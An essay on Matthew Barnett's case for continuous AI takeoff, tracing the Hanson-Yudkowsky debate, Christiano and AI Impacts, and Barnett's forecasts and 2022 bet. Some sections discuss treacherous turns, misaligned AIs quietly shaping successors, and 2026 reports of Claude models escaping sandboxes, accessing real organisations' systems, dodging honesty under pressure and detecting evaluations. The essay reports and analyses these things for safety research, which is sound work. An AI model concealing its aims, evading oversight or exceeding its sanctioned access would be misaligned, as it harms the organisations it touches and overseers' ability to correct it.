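# Matthew Barnett on continuous AI takeoff, 2019 to 2026

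## The debate over sudden or gradual AI progress before 2019

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, including the effects on the world during that time. People who study it disagree about how long it would last, whether it would depart from the earlier pace of progress, and whether one project would get far ahead of all the others. A view on takeoff is different from a timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. Someone could expect human-level AI to be fifty years away and still expect takeoff to last less than a week.

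Matthew Barnett joined this debate in late 2019 with a short forum post, "Misconceptions about continuous takeoff". The debate was already more than ten years old, and most of the post's terms come from it. Barnett later worked on AI forecasting at the research group Epoch AI and co-founded the company Mechanize.

### One machine or a whole economy

The dispute took its modern form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of posts on a blog they then shared. They later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

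Yudkowsky defended hard takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI system improves so fast that it soon outstrips the rest of the world. This happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better still. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained the idea with a bond. A constant investment pays a constant return, so the total grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner reinvests the returns, growth is proportional to the amount already there (dy/dt = my), and the total follows the compound-interest curve y = e^(mt). He argued that human brains have hardly changed while working on a growing pool of knowledge, and that even this has produced roughly exponential progress. Once the researcher itself starts to improve, he expected that the improvements would either soon stop yielding further improvements or accelerate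 out of control. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

The equation alone does not show that progress would be sudden. As a commenter under the post pointed out, m can take any value. The quantity doubles about every fourteen years at m = 0.05 per year and every five days at m = 50, and the formula sets no boundary between slow and fast. Yudkowsky doubted that mathematics could predict the path, and argued instead from several possible sources of sudden gain. An AI improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years might seize poorly defended computers across the internet. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster, but every later improvement would then run on all of that hardware, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a self-sustaining reaction. He also expected a jump once an AI could do AI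 theory well enough to rewrite the field's textbook. And he saw the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and humans as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold.

Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to improve the tools again, and keeps the gains to itself until it can take over most industries. He said Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison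 "flabbergasting". He argued that Engelbart's output fed back only weakly into the minds doing the work, and said the only event he would compare to self-improving AI was the origin of life.

The disagreement was mainly about where growth would happen. Hanson expected fast growth spread over many projects, because ideas leak and firms depend on one another. In *Economics of the Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Econlib (2008), he reasoned from the shifts to farming and to industry. If machine intelligence brought a comparable shift, growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, and a world economy that doubled about every 15 years would double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so the published figures do not quite agree.) In *Foom Debate, Again*, a 2013 restatement, Hanson counted three sudden and lasting accelerations in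 the past few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He said each spread its gains more equally than the one before. He called this a weak prior, and three cases are few, but anyone who expects a single machine to capture the next acceleration still needs to explain why it would break the pattern.

In Hanson's restatement, Yudkowsky's machine took over in something like a weekend. But in his own list of positions, dated 11 December 2008, Yudkowsky thought a foom would probably look fast to humans, but that his argument would still hold if it lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects had previously kept secrets for two years.

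In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between a roughly human-level system and one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Governments could respond to a slow takeoff with new institutions, but they would have almost no time to respond to a fast one. These categories don't separate the sides of the earlier debate, because Yudkowsky's two-year foom counts as moderate, and so does a rapid economic boom with no single winner if it takes that long to reach superintelligence.

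### The reassessment of 2018

In February 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, each published a piece, one day apart. The two pieces shifted the burden of proof in the debate.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, or the test becomes trivial. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one means 100%. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within a year without an earlier four-year doubling. Even the "slow" version is quick, since Christiano expected the whole transition to take only a few years. Some readers objected that economic figures may be a poor measure of technological progress.

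Christiano's main argument was that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, so somebody builds it first. He argued that a somewhat worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the general abilities of a human) would have nearly as large an effect, so weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time the powerful kind appears. He thought this was his real disagreement with believers in fast takeoff, who were planning for a world that looks much like 2018 until one project suddenly pulls ahead, while he was planning for one already in upheaval. He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that someone will have an AI that improves itself slowly before anyone has one that improves itself quickly.

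Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains are not so different from ours but who have almost no technology. If AI went through a chimpanzee stage, it would be nearly useless until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, and that human success at both is close to a side effect. He argued that AI developers will push their weaker systems hard towards usefulness, so those systems will not resemble chimpanzees. This reply is weaker for differences among humans, where selection came closer to rewarding technical skill, as Christiano acknowledged in discussion. He was never certain that takeoff would be gradual. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff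 as about one in three.

Grace approached the question through the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a discontinuity as an advance well above the past trend, and measures its size by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. In an example from the group's later investigation, a measure that has been rising by 2 a year stands at 600, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

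In the article, AI Impacts reviewed the reasons people give for expecting such a jump near AGI and found none compelling, though it called the question open. On self-improvement, it said that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow strong enough to dominate the world. A good quantitative model pointing to explosive growth would change the group's mind. Another argument was that smooth technical progress might cross a threshold at which the technology suddenly becomes far more valuable. In response, the group imagined a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, so buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, with no leap in value for money.

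The 2018 article relied on about five verified jumps of more than ten years of progress. AI Impacts then searched much more widely, and by April 2020 its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept updating, covered 38 trends. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and those of 100 years or more "large", and reserved "robust" for jumps that clearly departed from a well-formed trend.

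| Size of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| A century or more | 39 | 15 |
| Ten years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| A century or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 in the bottom row from just ten, because one event can affect several trends. Nuclear weapons, the most famous of the ten, represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. The others include the first transatlantic telegraph, the Pyramid of Djoser and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it.

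The researchers picked trends in which they suspected jumps, so these shares are closer to an upper bound on how common jumps are in technology at large. Even so, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found large jumps more common than she had thought. Nuclear weapons fit the argument about guns, since they brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, fits it less well. Aeroplanes' range had improved steadily for years, and once they could make the crossing, they did it about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Steady progress in range had produced a jump in a speed that people cared about. The two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, showed no jump of even ten years' progress, though this is a small sample.

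The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked and Nate Soares was director, gave only a partial answer at the time, in a 2018 forum post titled *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which opens by saying that it is not a proper response. In the post, Yudkowsky praised Grace's article for raising the level of the debate, but he did not see why evolution's indifference to science should explain away how quickly our ancestors got good at it. He also found it hard to tell when gradualists were using average rates of progress as evidence about AI and when they were just placing AI in a convenient category and demanding a heavy burden of proof.

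Soares thought the word "discontinuity" misdescribed his view, because he did not claim that a single AI must improve suddenly as it learns. In his view, different teams build different systems, each of which improves along its own curve, and some of those curves are very steep at the start. Google's search engine improved steeply between not working and working a little. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, was a rebuilt system on a steeper curve, rather than its predecessor AlphaGo with extra training. A newly built AI could therefore pass all human knowledge in an afternoon without any break in its own learning curve. For Soares, the question was whether the main gains would come from improvements to existing systems or from new designs.

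Grace replied that she had always meant one system doing much better than the previous one. That answers part of Soares's complaint, because her measure would count a new design that far outperforms its predecessor as a jump, and the historical record of such jumps is relevant to it. She and MIRI still disagreed about whether we can learn much about AI from that record. In April 2019 a forum user was still asking whether anyone had rebutted Christiano and AI Impacts. Yudkowsky did not respond to Christiano's essay in detail until September 2021, in the conversation published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

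### Speed and smoothness

Much of the confusion comes from treating "sudden" as one property, when it can mean either fast growth or a jump above the previous trend. Suppose two hypothetical machines both score 100 on a test today. Machine A's score has doubled every month since records began and continues to do so. After a year it is about 410,000, but its discontinuity is zero because it never left its trend. Machine B's score has risen by 2 points a year for decades. An upgrade then raises it to 300 overnight, which is a century of progress at the old rate, and afterwards it goes back to gaining 2 points a year. Ten years later it is 320, far below what A reached in one year without a jump.

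AI Impacts also conceded that an intelligence explosion would not strictly count as a discontinuity if each step were only a little faster than the last. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Scott Alexander compares such an explosion to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely.

Whether progress counts as smooth also depends on which curve is fitted to past data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if earlier ship sizes are extrapolated exponentially. But the growth of warships in that period was closer to a hyperbola, a curve whose doublings keep getting shorter, and on that curve Grace put the same ship only 11 to 13 years ahead. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over the last 10,000 years also fits a hyperbola, so an economy that began doubling every few years could break with the trend of the past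 century while continuing the longer one. Barnett based his definition of continuous takeoff on Grace's measure, requiring powerful AI to arrive roughly where past progress would lead one to expect it, so his definition also depends on the choice of curve.

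## What the 2019 post claimed, and the objections to it

Barnett wrote *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) more to correct mistakes he kept encountering about the gradualist position than to prove it right. He gave the date as "late 2019" in the text, and the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, had linked to the post by 6 November. He defined continuous takeoff as a scenario in which powerful AI develops roughly as past progress would have led us to expect. In other words, he wrote, no single project ever jumps ahead and creates an AI much more competent than anything before it.

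Barnett treated a break from the trend and one group's lead over the others as a single condition, but either can happen without the other. Every laboratory could speed up in the same year, which would break the trend without putting any of them ahead. One company could also gain slowly on its rivals for ten years and end up ahead without departing from its own trend. Several of the disputes in the comments arose because people had different halves of the definition in mind.

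### Fast progress without a leap

Barnett preferred the term "continuous" to the usual "slow" or "soft" because he thought the calendar time between AGI and superintelligence mattered less than whether single projects would break earlier trends. As an example of quick but continuous progress, he chose generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve through the competition. GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. Each paper added small improvements and more computing power to the one before, so none leapt far ahead of the others.

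A commenter objected that the progress in generated faces shows only what happens when a field starts receiving attention. Hardly anyone had tried to generate faces before 2014. Then the number of GAN papers grew from a few to thousands a year, computing budgets jumped, and researchers picked up easy gains that had been available for some time. General intelligence, the commenter argued, is already a target, so it has no such backlog. Barnett answered that he had never offered the faces as evidence of how AI would develop, only as an example of something both fast and continuous. He allowed that there might have been a discontinuity in 2014, when the work began. The reply succeeds, but the example then shows only that some developments are both fast and continuous, and gives no reason to think that AGI will be one of them.

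Another commenter raised AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which looked to them like the kind of leap that Barnett thought unlikely. Others in the thread quoted an analysis by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubted that AlphaGo's victory had been so sudden. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. But progress had slowed after that, and Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early, judging by reported performance. Barnett didn't use this defence. He said that, without data to hand, his impression was that AlphaGo had been a discontinuity in Go, and he guessed that DeepMind had spent far more on the game than anyone else. He expected smaller funding gaps for systems with economic value.

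By Barnett's own definition, a project that leaps ahead because of its budget has still leapt ahead, so his reply works only as a prediction that rivals will spend comparable sums on valuable AI. A commenter pointed out that in 2019 few groups were openly aiming at AGI, and DeepMind was by far the best funded of them. The same commenter nevertheless found a repeat of AlphaGo implausible, because it would require a sudden jump in capability that nobody could detect until someone had made it. In a later online discussion, one reader complained that AlphaGo's progress looks smooth only on a graph of its playing strength inside DeepMind's London office, over about four of the 54 years of computer Go. Yudkowsky objected in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that progress may look continuous only in retrospect, once people know which measure to graph.

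The 2019 post contains one forecast that can be checked against later events. Barnett expected GAN video to improve gradually from simple low-resolution clips to high definition, as GAN faces had, and said that high-definition GAN video in late 2019 would be unusual. DeepMind's DVD-GAN, published in July 2019, made clips of at most 256 by 256 pixels. Most of the field then moved to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it bit by bit until an image or a video remains.

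In April 2022 Jonathan Ho and colleagues at Google published an early video diffusion system that produced clips of 64 by 64 pixels, smaller than DVD-GAN's. That September Meta showed Make-A-Video, which produced clips at 768 by 768. About a week later Google's Imagen Video reached 1280 by 768, high definition by the usual standard, in clips of roughly five seconds. OpenAI's Sora followed in February 2024 with clips of up to a minute at 1920 by 1080.

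Barnett was right about where video was going and roughly right about the steps, but wrong about the technology that would get it there. The change of method fits Soares's picture from 2018, in which a new design starts out worse than the old one and then improves faster. Diffusion went from tiny clips to high definition in about six months, but two companies got there within days of each other, so no single project jumped ahead. Sora is harder to classify. It improved resolution only modestly, but it extended clips from a few seconds to a minute, and it looked like a leap to many people who saw it. Within about four months, Google's Veo and the Chinese company Kuaishou's Kling offered similar length and resolution. Progress therefore looks continuous on a graph of resolution, though there is a fair case for a short-lived jump in clip length.

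### Large differences in power

Barnett also argued that a continuous takeoff could leave power unevenly spread. Western European nations used the technology of the industrial revolution to conquer much of the world, and countries that could manufacture rifles kept a large advantage over those that could not. As far as he could tell, rifles never improved suddenly but got slightly better each decade, and the advantage came from having them when others did not.

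He referred readers to a stronger argument for the same conclusion in Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, a great power with a 30-year lead in technology could have taken over the world, since one warship of a new type could sometimes defeat every ship of the old type combined. If everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, and leads of that size are common in technology. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up in proportion, and noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan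 Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of his argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He compared this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as when most new ideas are public, the gap in seconds shrinks. He concluded that holding a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He still thought a short lead might be enough if someone could hold it.

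The retraction does little damage to Barnett's argument, which requires only that a large advantage be possible, and the rifle example shows that it is. A commenter objected to the example on different grounds, saying that European powers did not each have one enormous weapon. Their economies used many tools of varying quality that were better on average, and people in conquered countries kept some influence. The commenter argued that power would be much more concentrated if each country had one or two AI systems and one country's were far better. Barnett found it hard to see how that could happen without a discontinuity, because machine-learning systems are expensive to train but cheap to copy. The commenter replied that most computing power goes into running AI systems, and Barnett explained that he had meant the cost of running a single copy. Both points can be true, since a trained system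 is easy to copy but whoever owns the most hardware can run the most copies. Cheap copying is therefore only a partial safeguard against concentration.

### Self-improvement

One misconception was that anyone who doubted foom shared Hanson's expectation that the first human-level machines would be brain emulations, or "ems" (scanned human brains run as software). Readers assumed this because few people besides Hanson argued publicly against foom in the early years of the debate. Barnett pointed out that Christiano and AI Impacts rejected foom without relying on ems, and nobody in the comments disputed this.

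Recursive self-improvement drew more argument. The mathematician I. J. Good had reasoned that a machine far better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Barnett replied with a version of Christiano's argument, that somebody will have a machine that is not quite ultraintelligent before anyone has an ultraintelligent one. He argued that the new machine should therefore be compared with humanity and all its existing machines together, over which it would have only a modest advantage. He answered the objection that even a modest advantage compounds by saying that economies grow exponentially too, and people do not usually call that a discontinuity.

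A commenter thought this missed the real worry, which is growth faster than exponential. The difference matters a good deal for a small lead. Suppose two projects work in isolation, one of them 5% ahead, and the one behind takes eight years to double its ability. Under exponential growth at equal rates, every later doubling also takes eight years, and the leader stays 5% ahead forever. If growth is instead proportional to the square of ability (dy/dt = ky²), the project behind doubles in eight years, then four, then two, and its ability approaches infinity as year 16 nears. By year 15 it has improved 16-fold, but the leader is 4.2 times as capable. The gap in calendar time is still about nine months, the same as at the start, as with Kokotajlo's cars.

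Barnett accepted that anyone making this argument had understood the distinction between continuous and discontinuous takeoff. But he asked why growth should stay faster than exponential for any sustained period, since most systems with feedback don't grow hyperbolically. He said he would need strong theoretical reasons to think the difference important. The commenter, who was not defending a view of his own, noted that many kinds of growth are faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic.

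Barnett's request for a reason was fair, but this is the weakest of his replies. In the post he answered an easier argument than his opponents were making. World output over 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, so at least one important system seems to have grown that way. The example with the two projects meets one part of his definition of continuous takeoff but not the other. A nine-month lead is no discontinuity on a measure that counts years of progress, but the leader ends up far more competent than its rival. Whether real projects would behave like this depends on how freely ideas move between them and how hard further improvements become. Barnett discussed self-improvement at greater length in 2025 and 2026.

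### Second thoughts about the word

People had told Barnett that "gradual" or "incremental" described his idea better than "continuous". In a February 2020 post that collected the competing definitions of takeoff, he acknowledged that those words were more accurate mathematically. A continuous curve can be almost vertical, and a discontinuity can be too small to matter.

Barnett's other concession was more serious. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a person who extrapolated from the eighteenth century without foreseeing the industrial revolution would have been badly wrong about the nineteenth. Barnett thought that if history is a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, as Hanson believes, then continuous takeoff "as plainly defined is in trouble".

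The objection mostly weakens the definition's condition about trends. No single workshop or inventor suddenly pulled ahead of the rest of the world in the industrial revolution, so it still counts as continuous under the condition about projects alone. But the advice Barnett drew from his definition depends on both conditions. He wrote in the same post that if AI progress could arrive suddenly and without warning, the safety people expect from a continuous takeoff would disappear. He added that people might fail to act in time even when they could see rapid change coming.

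### Dealing with faults as they appear

That advice concerned AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some people Barnett had talked to thought this work was equally valuable however takeoff happened. He disagreed, and used the "treacherous turn" to explain why. In a treacherous turn, a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak, because its developers could still modify it, and turns against them once they can't.

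Developers could guard against this by being extremely cautious and trying to ensure that no system ever lies about its intentions. Or they could watch for systems that pursue the wrong goals, shut those down, and carry on. If a new AI might suddenly become far more capable than everything else, only the cautious approach makes sense, because there is no second attempt. If each AI is slightly better than the last, older AIs can help monitor newer ones, and no single system is more powerful than all the earlier ones combined. Barnett expected failures in that world to look like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista's. He concluded that alignment researchers should concentrate on problems that nobody can solve as they come up.

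The most discussed objection was that an AI too weak to win has no reason to rebel. It could join the existing systems, quietly influence the design of later ones so that they share its aims, and wait. If ordinary training methods reliably produce misaligned AI, most systems would eventually be misaligned, and nobody could use them to police one another. Barnett admitted he had explained himself poorly. He had meant that failed defections would come before successful ones, and that developers would learn from the failures and patch later systems. He would already count a system's ability to hide its intentions indefinitely as a successful defection. He agreed with the rest of the comment, and said he was "definitely not endorsing this as a normative standard for safety".

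This reply partly succeeds, because some weak systems probably will misbehave clumsily and early, as the objector agreed. But calling perfect concealment a "success" does not make it less likely, so the reply depends on early systems being bad at hiding. It also leaves two other comments unanswered. One person worried that companies would knowingly deploy misaligned AIs, because each deployment earns a lot of money and adds little to the total risk, until the combined power of those systems passes a threshold that nobody can predict. Another asked which failures would be easy to fix even with a perfect demonstration to study. If programmers keep patching a bad goal, the system may move to the nearest harmful behaviour that the patches do not cover.

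By 2026 there was evidence about both parts of the strategy, noticing faults and fixing them. Much of it concerns sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an AI can reach. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

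The search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January and its discovery to August, when staff were assembling records to share with METR, an AI evaluation group. In all four cases, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. This is close to the monitoring by older AIs that Barnett had described, and it seems to have worked. But it came months late, and a fault can do a lot of harm in seven months if capabilities are rising quickly.

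The record on fixing problems is better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was not better in every respect. Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files, an incident the company rated low in severity. It also reported that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

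Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that in tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. This is the sort of correction Barnett had in mind. However, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models still reach outside such sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, though they misbehave there far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made reaching outside much rarer.

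All of these figures come from tests. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the fall from 39% to 3.1% overstates how much Anthropic has corrected. In December 2026 the UK institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not establish that the fall is overstated, because a model can consider the possibility and act no differently, and the institute measured this in its own evaluation, not in Anthropic's sandbox tests. But it further weakens the weakest part of Barnett's reply about failed defections, since developers can learn only from failures that they see. A later critic of gradualism had granted that some early AI would partly understand its situation and avoid whatever its operators would notice, and predicted that the operators would be pleased with how well it behaved.

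Behaviour outside tests is a partial check. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 and found no overtly malicious actions, long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. This is mildly reassuring, though monitoring can miss deception that it isn't able to detect.

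## Long timelines, a lost bet and a scaling forecast, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Barnett turned from how takeoff would go to when powerful AI would arrive. In the post "Three reasons to expect long AI timelines", he argued that forecasters were ignoring several sources of delay, and said he found it hard to see AI transforming the world in the next fifty years. One forecast he had in mind was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, which estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need by comparing computers with brains and evolution. He thought the delays it left out would add a few decades, even on her more optimistic assumptions.

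Barnett pointed out that most technologies take decades to get from invention to wide use, and that regulation can delay them further, as it has with nuclear power. He also thought people overestimate how general a new AI technique is. In the 1950s and 1960s, many AI scientists expected that solving chess would lead to solving other mental tasks too. Barnett suspected people were making a similar mistake about language models, and he could not see how a descendant of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would come to manage a corporation.

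Several readers thought deployment lag would not apply to a truly general AI. Cars and fridges need factories and trained users, but an AI that can do every part of a human job would be more like a highly skilled immigrant, who finds work in weeks. Others objected that deployment was the wrong thing to forecast, because an AI can be dangerous while still inside the laboratory that built it, and rules about selling or using AI do little to slow people writing and testing code.

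Barnett answered that people can still intervene until a technology has wide effects, so the date of those effects is the one that matters for decisions. This argument works only if takeoff is fairly slow, so his long timeline depended on his view of takeoff. If a laboratory's system could outstrip the rest of the world in weeks, the decades that firms would have needed to adopt it would not give people time to intervene.

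The fifty-year figure was also weakly supported. One commenter noted that somebody could have made the same argument forty years earlier, and thought the delays justified adding perhaps five years to a forecast. Another showed Barnett a chart of new technologies spreading faster than they used to, which surprised him and changed his estimate. By 2023 he no longer agreed with parts of what he had written about generality, and thought an AI might do something very similar to a chief executive's work within perhaps five years, though he still considered regulation underrated.

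### The bet of April 2022

In April 2022 a forum post estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years, and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Barnett replied with Tamay Besiroglu, who also worked on AI forecasting and later co-founded Mechanize with him. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they offered to bet up to $1,000 against this forecast. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by the deadline.

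They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and a user called Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500. For 1 January 2030 they asked for three-to-one odds in their favour, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500. The 2030 bet was worth making if their chance of winning was above 25%, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it.

Critics took the odds as a sign that Barnett secretly had short timelines too. He replied that he did not believe in a fast takeoff and saw a "huge gap" between AI that does well on a handful of benchmarks and AI that reshapes the economy. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may think AI will have almost no economic effect until shortly before it takes over, so a bet on economic growth would not have tested their view. Both sides expected AI to do well on benchmarks before AGI arrived, which made benchmarks a fair test for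 both.

The bet's terms were less neutral than Barnett hoped. Two of the seven milestones concerned a dishwashing robot and self-driving cars, and the original poster replied that an AI could be superb at software, and start improving itself, while still being poor at handling objects. The odds were also a problem, because Helm-Burger's side of the 2030 bet made sense only for someone more than 75% sure that two milestones would be met by then. A person who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could consistently decline it. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so such a person should think them much more likely than AGI.

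Other readers complained that money is worth little to someone who expects catastrophe. This did not bother Helm-Burger, because he was betting on frightening progress rather than the end of the world.

Barnett lost confidence quickly. Within months, Google's Minerva model solved about half the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. He downloaded the problems and found many of them routine. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small, old model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could already do. Mostly because MATH now looked easy to him, he lowered his estimate of his chances to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, exactly the break-even point. In a later retrospective, he found fault with nearly every item in the bet and was surprised that so few people had taken the other side.

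| Milestone | Barnett's verdict in retrospect | Status on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years | Average well above 80%, but apparently not every subject |
| A training run of over 10^30 FLOP (arithmetic operations), or worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing power was doubling every six months, fast enough to lose easily | Operations far short; cost arguable |
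| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only standard methods | Met in 2024 |
| Over 80% on competition-level problems in APPS, a coding test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests | No clear result, as developers had moved to newer tests |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
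| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at near-human speed | Still probably right | Not met |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime | Not met |

Two milestones were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its o1 model had scored 94.8% on MATH, and in July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score. A strict reader could dispute the MATH result, because laboratories by then usually tested on a sample of 500 problems. If that result counts, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the 2026 bet five months before its deadline, along with the 2030 bet, which used the same list.

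Whether the other five milestones have been met depends heavily on the bet's wording. MMLU's virology questions contain so many errors that models averaging close to 90% overall still scored far below 80% on that subject. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, a two-thousandth of the bet's threshold, and cost roughly half a billion dollars. The cost would be higher at large cloud companies' prices, which the bet specified. Tesla published crash rates for supervised driving, but these leave out the mistakes that a human driver corrected, which the bet counted. A billion-dollar training run has very likely happened during 2026, given how much larger data centres have become, though companies rarely publish enough to prove it. The other four milestones still seem to lack a public result that clearly meets the terms.

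Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and paid. He had not formally lost, but he thought he very likely would, and that winning on a technicality would not be interesting. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023 and also paid.

### From about 2070 to 2047

By then Barnett had already shortened his timeline. In *Updating my AI timelines*, published in December 2022, he gave a median date of about 2047 for transformative AI, with around 2035 as the most likely year. He defined the event as the first year in which world output grows more than 30% above its previous peak, or something of comparable significance. He stressed that AI could be competent, general and dangerous well before then.

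The main reason was his experience with language models, including ChatGPT, which had come out a few days earlier. He had expected them to struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which one wrong step can ruin everything after it. This now seemed to him about as hard as summarising a document or following a plot, which they were already learning to do. He didn't think ChatGPT had major new abilities, but using it made him realise that he had underestimated GPT-3 because he had never been good at prompting it. He also regretted putting so little trust in a trend he had plotted in 2021, which pointed to human-level language models by 2030.

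He had also built a forecasting model, with a median of 2037. He did not trust it much, but he trusted it more than his intuition. He now gave more weight to the possibility that AI would speed up AI research and that companies would spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. Almost everyone else he followed was shortening their timelines, which he counted as evidence even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. He also cut the delay he expected regulation to cause from 20 years to between three and ten. The 2047 median also allowed for unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he and others were fundamentally wrong about AI. With none of those setbacks, he would weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039.

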